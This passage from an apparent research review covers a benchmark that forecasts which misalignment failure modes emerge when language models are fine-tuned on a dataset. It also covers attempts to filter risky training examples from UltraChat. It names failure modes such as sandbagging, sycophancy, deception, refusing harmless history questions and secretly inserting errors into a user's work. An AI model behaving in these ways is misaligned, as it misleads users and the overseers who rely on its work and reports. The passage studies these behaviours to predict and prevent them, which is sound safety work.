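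When the target models forecast their own behavior, their AUROC was 0.448, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 95 positive and 331 negative cases, the AUROC from guessing would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.03, so the shortfall could be chance. Chen and colleagues note that the target models are weaker than the other forecasters, so these models may be bad at forecasting in general.

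Researchers also disagree about whether models have privileged access to themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the conflicting evidence. In one study, models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior did so better than other models fine-tuned on the same task. Another team argued that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, and found no additional advantage for a model predicting itself.

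A further problem is that training a model to forecast its own behavior can change that behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuned models became much better at predicting their own acquiescence, a tendency to agree, but the fine-tuning also changed that tendency. A model could therefore learn to describe its old behavior accurately and still be wrong about how it behaves after fine-tuning.

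### The four signals

The decomposed forecaster uses the following information, all of which is available before anyone fine-tunes the target model on the new dataset:

- The base rate, $\alpha$, is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs on other models and datasets.
- Coherence, $\gamma$, is a score for how consistently and deliberately the data pushes toward the failure mode. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a report of up to 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the examples and gives a score from 0 to 100, which the team averages over five readings.
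- Breadth, $B$, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failure modes. Across datasets, it has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerge.
- The prior tendency, $b$, is the target model's misalignment rate on the failure mode before fine-tuning.

Logistic regression combines the signals by adding them up with fitted weights and converting the total into a probability:

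$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=-1.97+0.96\,\alpha-0.50\,\gamma+2.40\,B-0.19\,b$$

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training data. If all four are average, $s$ is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 48%. If the failure mode's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 71%.

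Breadth is the maximum of the coherence scores, so the two signals are almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.97. The regression gives breadth a large positive weight and coherence a negative weight that acts as a correction. The negative weight therefore doesn't mean that a coherent push toward deception makes deception less likely. Removing coherence and refitting the formula hardly changes the results.

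To measure how much reading the data contributes, Chen and colleagues refitted the formula with fewer signals. They calculated AUROC over the whole test, within each failure mode, and within each dataset. They fitted these versions to slightly less data than the one with an AUROC of 0.801.

| Signals used | Whole test | Within a failure mode | Within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
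| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Over the whole test, the base rate alone outperforms every directly prompted frontier model, even though it contains no information about the new dataset, because some failure modes emerge much more often than others. But it can't help a developer decide which of two datasets is more likely to cause deception, because the base rate for deception is the same for both. For such comparisons, reading the data raises the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.792. Reading the data does not improve predictions of which failure modes will emerge from a given dataset.

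Three of the four signals are also the same for every target model. For a given dataset and failure mode, the forecasts for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 can differ only through the prior tendency, which has a small and statistically uncertain effect. Chen and colleagues describe their method as "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator". This is a serious limitation, because the same insecure code had very different effects on the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

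### How much depends on the dataset

The team chose to focus on the data after analyzing the outcomes for the 12 weaker models. They first predicted each outcome from the average for its failure mode, then added the effect of the dataset and finally that of the model. The failure mode explained 8% of the variance, the dataset 33% and the model 19%. The remaining 40% comes from datasets affecting models differently and from noise in the outcomes.

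The dataset therefore mattered more than the model or the failure mode, but none of the three accounted for the largest share on its own. The decomposed forecaster adds a score for the data to a score for the model, so it cannot represent a dataset that is dangerous for one model and harmless for another.

Chen and colleagues describe the shares as upper limits because they fitted the averages to the same outcomes the averages are used to explain. The 20 datasets and 16 failure modes give about 320 averages for 2,336 outcomes. Even if the datasets had no effect, these averages would explain about 13% of the variance by chance. A standard correction lowers the dataset's share to roughly 26% and the model's to 15%, and raises the unexplained share to about half.

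The choice of datasets probably accounts for much of what is left. Data explains a larger share when the datasets differ more, as recipe D showed in the hypothetical refusal experiment. AlignmentForecastBench mixes deliberately flawed datasets with harmless ones, and its threshold ensures that failure modes rarely emerge from the harmless ones. A developer comparing several ordinary corpora would probably find that the choice of dataset explains a smaller share.

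Large differences in composition sometimes had little effect, even within the benchmark. As the share of sycophantic examples in UltraChat rose from 0 to 50%, failure modes appeared only slightly more often.

The way the team built the flawed datasets may also make their flaws easier to spot than those in real data. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers, and GPT-5 checked that each contained an identifiable example of the intended flaw. A GPT-5 monitor then rejected any answer that a safety reviewer would flag, so the flaws are subtle. But GPT-5 also audits the data for the forecaster, and it had already recognized the flaw in every one of these answers. The benchmark has no dataset like those Wang and colleagues used, in which neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o could detect the preference for Reagan. A forecaster that works from a written report would have no evidence of such a preference.

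### Filtering UltraChat

Chen and colleagues tested whether a forecaster that can recognize a risky dataset can also help remove the examples responsible. In each round, the forecaster flags the failure modes the dataset might cause. A classifier then reads every example along with the forecast and removes those that show a flagged behavior. The rounds stop when no failure mode has a predicted risk above its benign level.

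The forecasts made the classifier more accurate on a labeled mixture of harmless, sycophantic and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) examples. The classifier caught only 21% of the sandbagging examples with the forecasts, and 2% without them. With a more neutral prompt and no forecasts, it caught 9%, so the prompt's wording accounted for part of the difference.

The team then filtered 1,000 UltraChat examples that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter, removing 244. As a control, they removed 244 examples at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate, in percentage points, averaged over 15 failure modes with decreases counted as zero.

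| Target model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Filtering slightly reduced misalignment for the first three models. For GPT-4.1, removing examples at random worked better. For all three models, the apparent benefit of filtering was smaller than the shift caused by random removal, which barely changes a dataset's composition.

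Filtering had a larger effect when there was more to remove. After the team replaced a tenth of the UltraChat examples with sycophantic ones, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron. Both reductions were statistically significant, but the confidence intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs.

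Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model does in conversation. The team therefore tested versions of GPT-4.1 with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the target and another rates how concerning the target's behavior is, from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 audits of up to 30 turns, the average score was 2.82 for the original GPT-4.1, 2.95 after fine-tuning on unfiltered UltraChat and 2.91 after fine-tuning on filtered UltraChat. The difference between the two fine-tuned models is indistinguishable from zero. In audits of up to 10 turns, the model trained on filtered data scored slightly worse than the one trained on unfiltered data.

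These audits were a weak test of filtering because they could not establish that fine-tuning on unfiltered UltraChat had made GPT-4.1 worse.

### Limits of the benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, so it is unknown whether the forecasts would work for larger datasets, pretraining or reinforcement learning. They also used only one training recipe per model. Zhang and colleagues point out that many claims about which data cause misalignment don't account for simple training settings such as the learning rate. The decomposed forecaster would give the same probability regardless of these settings, even though Schreiber and Goldstein removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment by lowering the learning rate.

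A loss of ability could also register as misalignment in the multiple-choice labels, a problem that Domingues and colleagues raise about the field in general. Before fine-tuning, the target models choose the misaligned option about 3% of the time, while random guessing would select it 25% of the time. If fine-tuning made a model answer 8% of the questions at random, its misalignment rate would rise from 3% to nearly 5% on every failure mode. This would look like broad misalignment, and the threshold would exclude it only if harmless fine-tuning damaged the model about as much.

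The labels hardly changed when the team resampled the models' answers. The team used the same fine-tuned models for this check, so it doesn't measure how often a failure mode would emerge with one fine-tuning seed but not another.

Finally, a yes-or-no forecast doesn't indicate how severe a problem will be. A rise in deception from 3% to 5% can get the same label as a rise from 3% to 60%, and a forecast of 90% is compatible with either. Excluding the harmless datasets, 15% of positive cases involved a rise of less than 1 point. The forecast also counts failures equally even when they differ greatly in harm, such as refusing harmless history questions and secretly inserting errors into a user's work. If two datasets have the same predicted risk, a developer would still have to train and test the models to learn which dataset is worse.
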